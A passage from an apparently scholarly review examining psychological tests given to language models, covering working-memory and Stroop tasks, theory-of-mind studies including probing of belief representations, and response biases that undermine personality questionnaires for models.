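In 2024, Dongyu Gong and colleagues gave n-back tasks to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Its performance fell sharply as *n* rose from 1 to 3, and they concluded that the model, like people, had a working memory capacity of about three items. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), Hu and Lewis suspected that some models were doing a different task from the one in the instructions.

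Hu and Lewis tested GPT-3.5 and seven open models released in 2024 or earlier. The models had to name the letter they were comparing with the current one, which showed how far back they had looked. All eight performed 1-back perfectly. On 2-back, the four weakest named the correct letter only 9 to 15% of the time. Hu and Lewis examined one of these, Qwen 1.5 14B, more closely and found that it almost always named the letter one step back. A person who made such regular errors would appear to have misunderstood the instructions. Even after ten short practice sequences with corrections, the model did not improve enough to give two correct answers in a row.

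Gemma 2 27B, one of the two middling models, began each sequence of 24 letters with the right task but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. The more of its earlier answers Hu and Lewis replaced with 1-back answers, the more often it went on to give 1-back answers itself. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the correct letter 99% of the time on 2-back and 57% on 10-back. After worked examples of increasing difficulty, it reached 72% on 10-back.

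There is a strong case that the weakest models misunderstood the task, because their errors fit another specific task, and exceeding their memory capacity would be more likely to produce scattered errors. Gemma could do the task at first but then drifted away from it, which looks more like a lapse of executive control than a misunderstanding or a shortage of memory.

The same problem may affect the 2026 scores. A third of the letters in Hu and Lewis's sequences were matches, so a model that always answered "different" would be right 67% of the time. If de Langis and colleagues used a similar proportion, Llama 3.1 8B could have scored 68% on 2-back and 67% on 3-back without remembering any earlier letters. In Hu and Lewis's study, the same model named the right letter in 2-back only 14% of the time.

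### The Stroop task with longer lists

The Stroop task also tests attentional control. Participants see colour words printed in coloured ink and name the ink colour, so the answer for RED printed in blue is "blue". This is difficult because people read words automatically. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave the task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models from 2024, as images of lists of up to 40 words. The study appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026.

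In a Stroop test where every word conflicted with its ink colour, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40, according to PNAS Nexus' summary, *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed more accurate through 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. Dolan (2026), *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives lower figures for the longest lists, 1% and 10%. People stay at around 95% even in tests lasting up to an hour, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*.

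In the study's control tests, the models named the colour of strings of Xs almost perfectly, so they could distinguish the colours. The abstract in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports that they also read the words almost perfectly. Long lists alone therefore do not explain the errors. These controls are converging operations, and they make the conflict between word and colour the most likely cause.

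Patel and colleagues concluded that transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, lack executive control. Their evidence does not support a conclusion that broad, because they tested only transformers and so could not tell whether the architecture or the training was responsible. Patel told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, but argued that this would be a task-specific skill and not a general form of control.

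Knowing a test may not be enough to pass it. In January 2025, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, without any instructions. The model recognised the Stroop task but named only seven of the ten colours correctly.

In September 2025, the team ran a smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvements. TechRadar adds that GPT-5 could do the task perfectly in its "Thinking" mode by writing and running code. Patel compares this to a person blurring their vision so they cannot read the words. The comparison is fair if the test is meant to measure whether a model can suppress reading, but using code would count as a success in a test of whether it can follow an instruction.

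In card sorting, n-back and the Stroop task, at least some models did worse as the task went on, and on n-back and the Stroop task they fell back on an easier response. These results could be real convergence on a weakness in keeping to an instruction. They could also reflect a shared confound, because a model's earlier answers stay in the conversation and it may copy its own mistakes. The effect of the planted answers on Gemma suggests that copying plays a part. A long conversation does not always cause a decline, since accuracy in the false-memory task did not fall over 168 questions. Researchers could test the copying explanation by correcting each wrong answer in the conversation before the model continues.

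### A larger comparison with people

In *CogBattery* (July 2026), Hou, Jiang and colleagues gave text versions of 13 paradigms to 54 open models from 23 families, with up to 141 billion parameters. They compared the models' results on each paradigm with published human data. All but three of the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

They used three tests of attentional control. The Stroop task gave the ink colour as a written label, and the flanker task used arrows. In the go/no-go task, the participant responds to one colour and withholds a response to another. The table also includes false alarms on the 2-back task, where the participant reports a match for an ordinary letter that does not match.

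| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine models with at least 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-back: false alarms | 0.071 | 0.328 | 0.42 |
| Stroop: increase in error rate with conflict | 0.051 | 0.371 | 0.09 |
| Flanker: increase in error rate with conflict | 0.059 | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| Go/no-go: failures to hold back | 0.214 | 0.254 | 0.00 |

On the Stroop task, the models' average accuracy fell from 0.926 when word and colour matched to 0.555 when they conflicted, while people's fell only from 0.976 to 0.925. On conflicting trials, the models answered with the word instead of its colour 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. This is the error one would expect if the models were failing to suppress reading.

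The three control tasks support different conclusions. The larger models did much better on the Stroop task, and their remaining difference from people could be due to chance. This is compatible with Patel's results, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did well on short lists. On the go/no-go task, the larger models always held back when they were supposed to, while people failed to do so about a fifth of the time. This does not show that the models have better inhibition, because people slip mainly because they have to respond fast, and the text version has no time limit. On the flanker task, the difference between all 54 models and people was not statistically reliable.

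Size did not help with 2-back, although the estimate for the nine larger models is very uncertain. The models also barely distinguished true matches from *lures*, letters that had appeared recently but in the wrong position. Only the three models that reasoned step by step did so better than people, and none of them had more than 14 billion parameters, so it is hard to attribute the other models' failures to a fixed limit on memory. Some may have misunderstood the task, as Hu and Lewis suggested, and 16 of the 54 gave nearly the same answer every time. But the excess of false alarms remained when Hou and colleagues removed those 16.

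CogBattery's results for operation span differ from those of de Langis and colleagues. Its 54 models recalled 58% of the letters correctly and people recalled 76%, although the difference disappeared among models that could manage the shortest lists. CogBattery includes some very small models and scores the task differently, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. They do show that whether language models exceed human working memory depends on which models researchers choose.

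No people took the text versions of the tasks, so some of the differences may come from the changes to the tasks. Hou and colleagues also did not test any closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT. None of the studies discussed here reports results for a leading closed model released after September 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Do tests of the same ability go together?

Hou and colleagues also examined whether tests of the same human ability measure a single ability in a model, as any claim of convergence assumes. They sorted the 13 tasks into five groups by what psychologists use them to study: working memory, cognitive control, memory for events, social reasoning, and judging one's own accuracy. If the groups correspond to abilities that models have, a model's scores on some tasks in a group should help predict its scores on the others.

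The researchers left out one family of models at a time and tried to predict its models' scores on each of the 13 tasks. They first used a general measure of how well the models did on the other 12 tasks, then added the models' scores on tasks from the same group. Adding these scores reduced the prediction error by 3.0%, with a 95% interval from −5.9% to 6.0%, so the groups may not have helped. Of the 600,600 ways to divide the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes, 14.6% did at least as well as the psychologists' grouping.

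To check whether the null result came from a weak test, Hou and colleagues simulated models whose scores were grouped about as strongly as people's. In 97 of 100 simulations, the correct grouping ranked among the best 5%, which makes the null result more informative. In a sample of 345 people who did five of the tasks, correlations within groups were on average 0.16 higher than correlations between groups, whereas in the models they were 0.02 lower. However, the uncertainty is large enough that the true difference between people and models could be zero. The results concern only task scores and do not show whether different parts of a network support different abilities.

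A model's general level of performance was a better guide to its scores. A single dimension accounted for 39% of the variation across the 13 tasks and had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. De Langis and colleagues also found in 2026 that larger models did better on the span tasks. A large model may therefore score well on two tests of working memory because larger models do better on most tests.

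## Theory of mind in language models

Language models also score well on many theory-of-mind tests, and here researchers have gone further in checking what the scores mean. They have rewritten the test stories, compared a model's answers with one another, and altered the activity inside networks to see how this affects the answers.

The debate began in February 2023, when Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, posted *Theory of mind may have spontaneously emerged in large language models*. Kosinski had given models false-belief stories as text. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories for the study, which made it less likely that the models had seen them in training. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 got 93% right, about the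 level of a nine-year-old. The version published in 2024 scored models more strictly, giving credit for a story only if the model also correctly answered matched versions in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75% of the 40 tasks, which Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare to the level of six-year-olds.

### A bag of popcorn

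One of Kosinski's stories is about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. Kosinski had the model continue sentences about the story and looked up the token probabilities. After a sentence in which Sam opens the bag and looks inside, GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. After "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Each word appears twice in the story, so a preference for the more frequent word cannot explain the difference.

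*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) used a transparent bag in the task where Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam can now see the popcorn, so she should not believe the label, but GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95% probability to "chocolate" as her belief about the contents. The model also answered "chocolate" after three other changes that should have stopped Sam from believing the label.

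| Change to the story | Probability that GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Ullman also altered a story like the one about Sally and Anne. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and later both come back. When GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about where Mark thinks the cat is, it gave "basket" a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

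Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh the successes. Suppose a machine answers 100 easy multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is over 99%, but the one failure suggests that it has memorised a times table and never learned to multiply, since a memorised table would cover only the easy problems.

GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to details that should not matter. With the transparent bag, it correctly favoured "popcorn" (58%) when the sentence was about what Sam loves eating. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported the opposite, apparently because the prompt contained an extra space.

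### A battery of tests and a misleading success

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave a whole battery of tests to GPT and LLaMA2 models and to 1,907 people. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, *faux pas* and a set of short stories about matters such as lies and misunderstandings. Each model took the tests in 15 separate sessions, according to *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*

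GPT-4 did at least as well as people on every test except faux pas, in which a character says something hurtful without realising it. LLaMA2 did better than people only on that test. The speaker in a faux pas story never knows the fact that makes the remark hurtful, so a model that assumes everyone is ignorant will get full marks. Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and concluded that LLaMA2's success may well have come from this bias. GPT-4 scored low because it avoided definite conclusions, not because it failed to work out what the speaker knew.

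The false-belief stories were less informative. *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* notes that people and models both scored near the maximum, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

A model could score well across a battery of tests for several reasons. It may have a general ability to work out what people believe and want, and what they will do as a result. It may have learned narrow strategies, such as "people look for things where they left them", each of which works for one kind of story. Or it may have a fairly general ability that is not about minds, such as keeping track of who did what to which object, which may be enough to pass the tests. GPT-4's results on the battery fit the first explanation best, while LLaMA2's faux pas score is a clear case of a narrow strategy.

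### Do the altered stories ask for more?

An altered story may be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to other minds. The question about the transparent bag could impose auxiliary demands, because a reader has to infer that Sam looks at the bag while reading the label, sees the popcorn, and recognises it.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding the missing inferences one at a time. In a typical story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The team used 14 stories and ran each version 20 times on GPT-3.5 and 20 times on a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

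| What Anna does after reading the label | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 22% | 20% |
| Looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Looks at it and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| Looks at it and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, so the word was probably not the obstacle. The last two rows are converging operations, which test whether the answers improved because the story was longer or because it mentioned Anna's mental state at all. Neither accounts for most of the gain. GPT-4 could apparently use the fact that Anna had recognised the ice cream when the story stated it, but did not infer it otherwise.

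This only partly answers Ullman. Working out what people know from what is in front of them is a large part of theory of mind, so it seems generous to call it an auxiliary demand. The results do show that GPT-4's failure was narrower than a general inability to reason about beliefs, and that GPT-3.5, which remained near chance even with all the help, had further problems.

Newer models do much better on the altered stories. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case the models had been trained on the originals. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 questions, including those about a see-through box with a misleading label. Without it, Claude got full marks on four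 of those ten and half marks on the other six. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes the label himself. Claude without reasoning first answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

No model got full marks on the other four questions, which came from two stories about a moved flower. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes back and enters the room, not knowing that the flower has been moved. De Haan and colleagues counted "suitcase" as correct, because the flower is in plain view, and suggested that the models failed because they could not picture the scene.

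A simpler explanation is that the question is ambiguous. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room before the question is asked. The new version omits that sentence, so a reader could reasonably say that Adu still thinks the flower is on the chest as he walks in. De Haan and colleagues don't report how people answered, so we can infer little about the models from these failures. But Claude's reasoning summary describes the story as a "classic false belief task", so Claude may have matched it to a familiar pattern without considering what Adu could see.

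Other results suggest that such matching does happen. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, who used reworded stories of the Sally-Anne type. In some stories the character misses the move and has a false belief, while in others the character's belief is true. OpenAI's o3-mini can spend more or less effort on reasoning, and its scores changed with that effort as follows.

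| Reasoning effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini got nearly every false-belief question right and most of the true-belief questions wrong. Its average score did not change, so it may have become more likely to say that people are mistaken without getting better at telling when they are. A researcher who used only false-belief stories would have reported a large improvement. OpenAI's o1 did not show the same trade-off. It got at least 96% of the false-belief questions right at every level of reasoning effort, and its true-belief score rose with more reasoning from 37% to a still poor 49%. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and later models may not have this bias.

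### Two puzzles with the same structure

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, started from a definition instead of a children's test. They define a theory of mind as a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, which does not have to resemble the human version. The model has to be *coherent*, combining beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way. It also has to be *abstract*, so that it applies to situations that look quite different, and *consistent*, so that explaining an action relies on the same principles as predicting one.

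To test for coherence, the team described a room in which a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt stated what Jason believed was in each container, what was really in it and which fruit he liked, and GPT-4o predicted which container he would open. They ran all 243 combinations and recorded the token probabilities.

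Jason should cross the room only if he believes that the basket contains a fruit he likes and the box does not. If he likes only apples, he must believe that the box contains only oranges and that the basket contains either only apples or both fruits. The same reasoning gives two cases for oranges, so he should cross in four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. A model that always answered "box" would therefore be right 85% of the time, and GPT-4o did better than that. Its predictions agreed more closely with a set of rules that takes account of beliefs, desires and distance than with versions of the rules that left something out.

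The test for abstractness used a second puzzle with an exact counterpart to every case in the fruit puzzle. The character is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. If GPT-4o applied the same theory to both puzzles, its answers to the first should predict its answers to the second.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two puzzles |
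|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| Beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| Desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

To test consistency, the researchers compared GPT-4o's explanations with its own predictions. Suppose GPT-4o is told that Jason, who likes only apples, went to the basket, and it infers that he believed the box had apples in it. If it is then given that belief and asked where Jason will go, it should answer "box", which doesn't match what he did. A consistent theory, even an odd one, would never produce this mismatch. In both puzzles, GPT-4o's explanations often failed to predict the action they were meant to explain. They also failed a stricter check against the probabilities that Bayes's theorem would give.

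Muchovej and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o lacks a theory of mind, but the low correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Waiting 85 minutes for a better film may not be as much trouble as walking 50 steps for an apple, so a person with an excellent theory of mind might also answer the two puzzles differently. The study compared GPT-4o with a set of rules and did not report how people answer them. A correlation between probabilities can also be low when a model makes the same choices with different degrees of confidence.

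The consistency test doesn't have this weakness, because it compares the model only with itself. It is the best evidence so far that at least one capable model made sensible predictions about people without using one unified theory, which favours the idea of narrow strategies. The high correlation for beliefs is an exception, and suggests that GPT-4o had something more general for beliefs than for desires. Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024, without step-by-step reasoning. They expect similar results from other models, but the reasoning models of 2026 could well be more consistent, and the test would be easy to repeat on them.

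### How much can a model learn from word patterns?

If models can learn to track beliefs just by predicting text, then children might also learn part of their theory of mind from language. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 41 open models from five families, using 192 passages built from 12 scenarios. In one scenario, David stores wine in the garage and Marta later moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he is there. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to "garage" and "fridge".

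The design rules out several shortcuts. Half the passages involve a true belief, so a model that always chose the original place would score 50%. The team also varied which place came first in the passage and which came last, and mentioned each place twice.

Only 14 of the 41 models reliably gave different answers depending on whether the character had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each read one passage. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. No model's probabilities fully accounted for how people's answers depended on what the character knew.

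Both people and models were more likely to choose the original place after "thinks" than after a phrase about going to look, even when the character had seen the move. People often say "he thinks" when they suspect that he is wrong, and a model could learn this from text. The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. The same tendency may have contributed to GPT-3.5's mistake about Mark and the cat, since the probability of "basket" fell from 99% to 54% when Ullman's sentence was about where Mark would look.

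So word patterns seem to be enough to produce the effect of "thinks" and some sensitivity to what characters know, but not as much sensitivity as people have. This conclusion applies to open models continuing a sentence. The largest in the main analysis had about 32 billion parameters. The leading closed models would probably do better, but Trott and colleagues left them out because nobody outside the companies knows what went into them.

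Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave the same passages to copies of models that developers had saved at different points in training. The Pythia models, which trained on about a tenth as much text as the Olmo2 models, stayed at chance at every size. Among the Olmo2 models, only those with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in the main stage of training, after they had processed far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

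Rivière and colleagues then asked simpler questions about the same scenes, such as where the wine was at the end. The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to answer these before questions about beliefs. One would expect this order if reasoning about beliefs depends on tracking the facts, so it is weak evidence of a real ability.

The same model made mistakes that are hard to reconcile with a coherent picture of the scene. It could identify who had moved the object, but not who had put it in its original place. When the last sentence was about what Marta "thinks", it favoured the garage, although she had moved the wine to the fridge herself. It was also more likely to give the wrong place for Marta when David had a false belief. Later training to follow instructions helped with some of the false-belief passages but did not remove the effect of "thinks". In this model, at least, correct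 answers seem to come from several overlapping heuristics.

### Beliefs inside the network

All of these studies infer a process from answers. With an open model, researchers can also look for the belief in the model's internal activity. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used short stories to do this. In one, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, a colleague replaces the milk with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or does not. The researchers recorded activity in Mistral-7B's *attention heads*, the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another. They then trained a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier, to read from this activity whether a statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

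Many heads carried information about what was true. A small group in the middle layers also carried information about what Noor believed, and probes could decode it with over 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that watches video.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, just as area 17 might be active during imagery without contributing to it. Zhu and colleagues therefore pushed the activity of these heads in the direction identified by the probes as "Noor believes this and it is false". Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 33% to 66%. Pushing in a random direction had no effect. Pushing in the direction found with one kind of question also helped somewhat with others, such as predicting what Noor would do next.

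True-belief accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, so part of the gain may come from the bias towards false beliefs that appeared in o3-mini. But the share of stories for which Mistral answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%, which a simple bias would not produce. For a second model, DeepSeek-7B, that share rose only from 37% to 38%, so the intervention mostly exchanged one kind of error for another.

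Researchers can also disagree about what an intervention has changed. Chulo and Joshi (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) raised the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B on similar stories from 32.5% to 46.7%, then used probes for 45 mental activities to examine what had changed inside the model. Activity related to emotion increased most, and they concluded that theory of mind in these models depends on emotional understanding. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the probes' labels may not fit what they detect and even the improved accuracy was below the 50% that guessing between two answers would have given.

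Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went furthest in working out how a model arrives at its answer. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B and found similar results in a smaller model and a larger one.

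They proposed that the model marks each person, container and drink as first or second in the story, and stores the marks for a person and container alongside the drink that goes with them. In their account, when the question arrives, the model uses the marks for Carla and her cup to find the right drink's mark, then uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

To test this, they ran the model on a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the activity at the last word of that prompt into the same position in the original run. If the copied activity contains the answer itself, the model should say "tea". If it contains only the ticket, which refers to the first drink, the model should say "beer", because beer is the first drink in the original story.

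When the researchers copied activity from the late layers, the model said "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it from a range of middle layers, the model consistently said "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, and it is hard to see why a model that relied on memorised test answers would give it. The intervention adds evidence that a correct answer alone does not provide, because many processes would lead a model to say "coffee", but few would lead it to say "beer" after this particular change.

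The experiment is evidence that the model uses a systematic method rather than many remembered examples, but it is less clear that the method is about beliefs. When Carla cannot see Bob, she believes her cup contains what she put in it, so the model can answer by tracking who filled which container. The stories also include no false beliefs. A character who didn't see a container being filled doesn't know what is in it, and Powell and colleagues pointed out that infants could pass some tests by distinguishing only between knowing and not knowing.

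Prakash and colleagues partly answered this objection. In stories where Bob can observe Carla, the model uses a further step of the same kind to add what she did to what Bob knows. Copying the activity that carries this information changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink. They also found the mechanism in another set of stories, from which Zhu and colleagues took the one about Noor, and in which some characters do have false beliefs. Povinelli could reply that a rule linking "can observe" to "knows" is still only a rule. But researchers can see what the rule connects in a language model, which nobody can yet do in a chimpanzee. The results are consistent with the model having an ability to track people, objects and access to information that works for beliefs in simple stories but isn't specific to minds.

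### Beyond stories

Most of this evidence comes from false-belief tests. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the 58 papers it covered used them, and that GPT models were tested most often. A model that tracks who put what where will do well on many of these tests, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of theory of mind than the number of tests suggests.

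Predicting what someone believes is also different from acting on the prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but do not always act in line with another person's state of mind even when they describe it correctly. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) addresses this problem with strategic games, in which people and models have to anticipate what an opponent will do. Recognizing a familiar story pattern helps little in these games, because the right move depends on the opponent.

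## Personality and risk-taking in language models: measures that disagree

A language model may correctly predict what someone believes but fail to act on that prediction. Similarly, a model's description of itself can differ from its behavior. Researchers have given language models many questionnaires about personality, values and attitudes to risk, most of which were written for people. If a model describes itself as cautious and also makes cautious choices, the two results support each other, but if it doesn't make cautious choices, at least one of the measures is probably not measuring caution.

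### Traits and methods in one table

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to check this. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table.

Suppose a psychologist measures sociability and risk-taking, which we assume are unrelated. People fill in a questionnaire about each trait. The psychologist also counts how many strangers they talk to at a party and records how much they bet in a game. Each score depends partly on the trait, partly on the method (a habit of ticking "agree", for example, affects both questionnaire scores) and partly on chance. Two scores correlate to the extent that they share a trait or a method. In both columns below, chance accounts for the 30% of the variation that trait and method do not explain.

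| Scores compared | Trait 60%, method 10% | Trait 10%, method 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods (sociability questionnaire and strangers talked to) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Different traits, same method (the two questionnaires) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Different traits, different methods (sociability questionnaire and size of bets) | 0 | 0 |

*Convergent validity* means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, as they do in the first column. *Discriminant validity* means that measures of different traits do not agree too closely, even when they use the same method. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new trait called "smartness". If smartness scores correlate strongly with intelligence scores and predict job success equally well, we don't need the new word.

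The full table also includes each measure's reliability, meaning how consistent its scores are. According to Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*, these should be the highest values in the table. In the example, reliability is 0.70 in both columns because a habit of ticking "agree" produces scores as consistent as those a trait produces, so a psychologist with only one questionnaire could not tell which column described it.

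### Agreeing with opposite statements

Sühr and colleagues found that language models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, looked for the same problem in 56 models. Ten were proprietary, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, and 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

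Their personality questionnaire has 300 items on the *Big Five* traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Two of the neuroticism items are "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), an anxious person might answer 5 and 1, and a calm person 1 and 5. A model that answers 4 to both has a *directional response bias*, a tendency towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. Researchers normally reverse the score of the second item, turning its 4 into a 2, so this model would average 3. It would look anxious on a questionnaire with only items like the first, and calm on one with only items like the second.

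To separate the trait from the bias, let *t* be a respondent's neuroticism and *b* the bias. Before reverse-scoring, the average answer is *t* + *b* for items like "I worry about things" and 6 − *t* + *b* for items like "I keep my cool". A higher *t* raises the first average and lowers the second, while a higher *b* raises both. Across respondents, the two averages should therefore correlate negatively if people or models differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in the bias.

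For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. Under this simple account, the share of the systematic differences due to bias is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation. That gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Meyer and colleagues' first finding is that, across all five traits, this share was 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models. The models' correlations stayed positive without the five models that gave the same answer to every item.

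These percentages describe differences between models, not the answers of any one model. If developers had trained all 56 to be equally calm, the models would differ little in neuroticism, and even a small bias could account for most of the variation. But equally calm models should score well below the middle of the neuroticism scale, and these models' scores tended to cluster near the middle on every trait. That is more like what one would expect if many models' answers depended little on the content of the items.

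Second, the bias was smaller in more capable models but did not disappear. Among the open models, its size correlated only weakly with the number of parameters (−0.14 to −0.25, none statistically significant). The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large as people's on openness and extraversion. Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so a general tendency to please users cannot explain the bias.

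### Why the scores looked reliable

The third finding concerns reliability, which psychologists often judge by whether people who score high on one item of a questionnaire also score high on the others. They summarise this with a number called *Cronbach's alpha*. Meyer and colleagues calculated it for 29 measures: the five personality scales, 21 other questionnaire scales and three tasks in which the model chooses between gambles. When all or nearly all the items pointed in the same direction, alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider very good. When about half pointed each way, models that scored high on one item no longer tended to score high on the others, and on one task alpha was −0.52.

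A bias towards high answers would be enough to produce this pattern. If a high answer means more of the trait on every item, a model with this bias scores high on all of them, so the items correlate. If a high answer means less of the trait on five of ten items, those five are reverse-scored. The bias then makes 20 pairs of items correlate positively and 25 negatively, so the average correlation is slightly below zero. Across the 29 measures, the share of reversed items correlated with internal consistency at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. The pattern in models held under ten ways of presenting the questions and collecting the answers.

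The same check works for gambles. If the risky option is B in one problem and A in the next, a model that always picks B will appear to seek risk in the first and avoid it in the second. The tasks provide weaker evidence than the questionnaires, though, because there were only three tasks, and in one of them the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses, as people often do, could therefore appear to be choosing by position.

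Fourth, researchers can change a model's profile by choosing different items. Meyer and colleagues scored each model twice, once using only the items that pointed towards the trait and once using only the reversed items. On their index of how far the two profiles differ, people's averaged answers scored 0.09, while the proprietary models averaged 0.23 and the open models 0.48. This comparison makes people look more consistent than they are, because averaging their answers first lets individual biases cancel out. The negative correlations in the personality data do not have this problem, since they compare individuals with individuals.

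A personality questionnaire can measure one trait in two ways, with items where agreement indicates more of the trait and items where it indicates less. After the second set is reverse-scored, models that appear more neurotic on one set tend to appear less neurotic on the other. The questionnaire therefore lacks convergent validity for comparing models, even without considering their behavior.

It also seems to lack discriminant validity. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Models trained to follow instructions gave more socially desirable answers than versions without that training. Differences in how much of this training models had, or how strongly they responded to it, could make several traits rise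 and fall together. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, so the questionnaire was little use for telling models apart.

### Reference letters and housing advice

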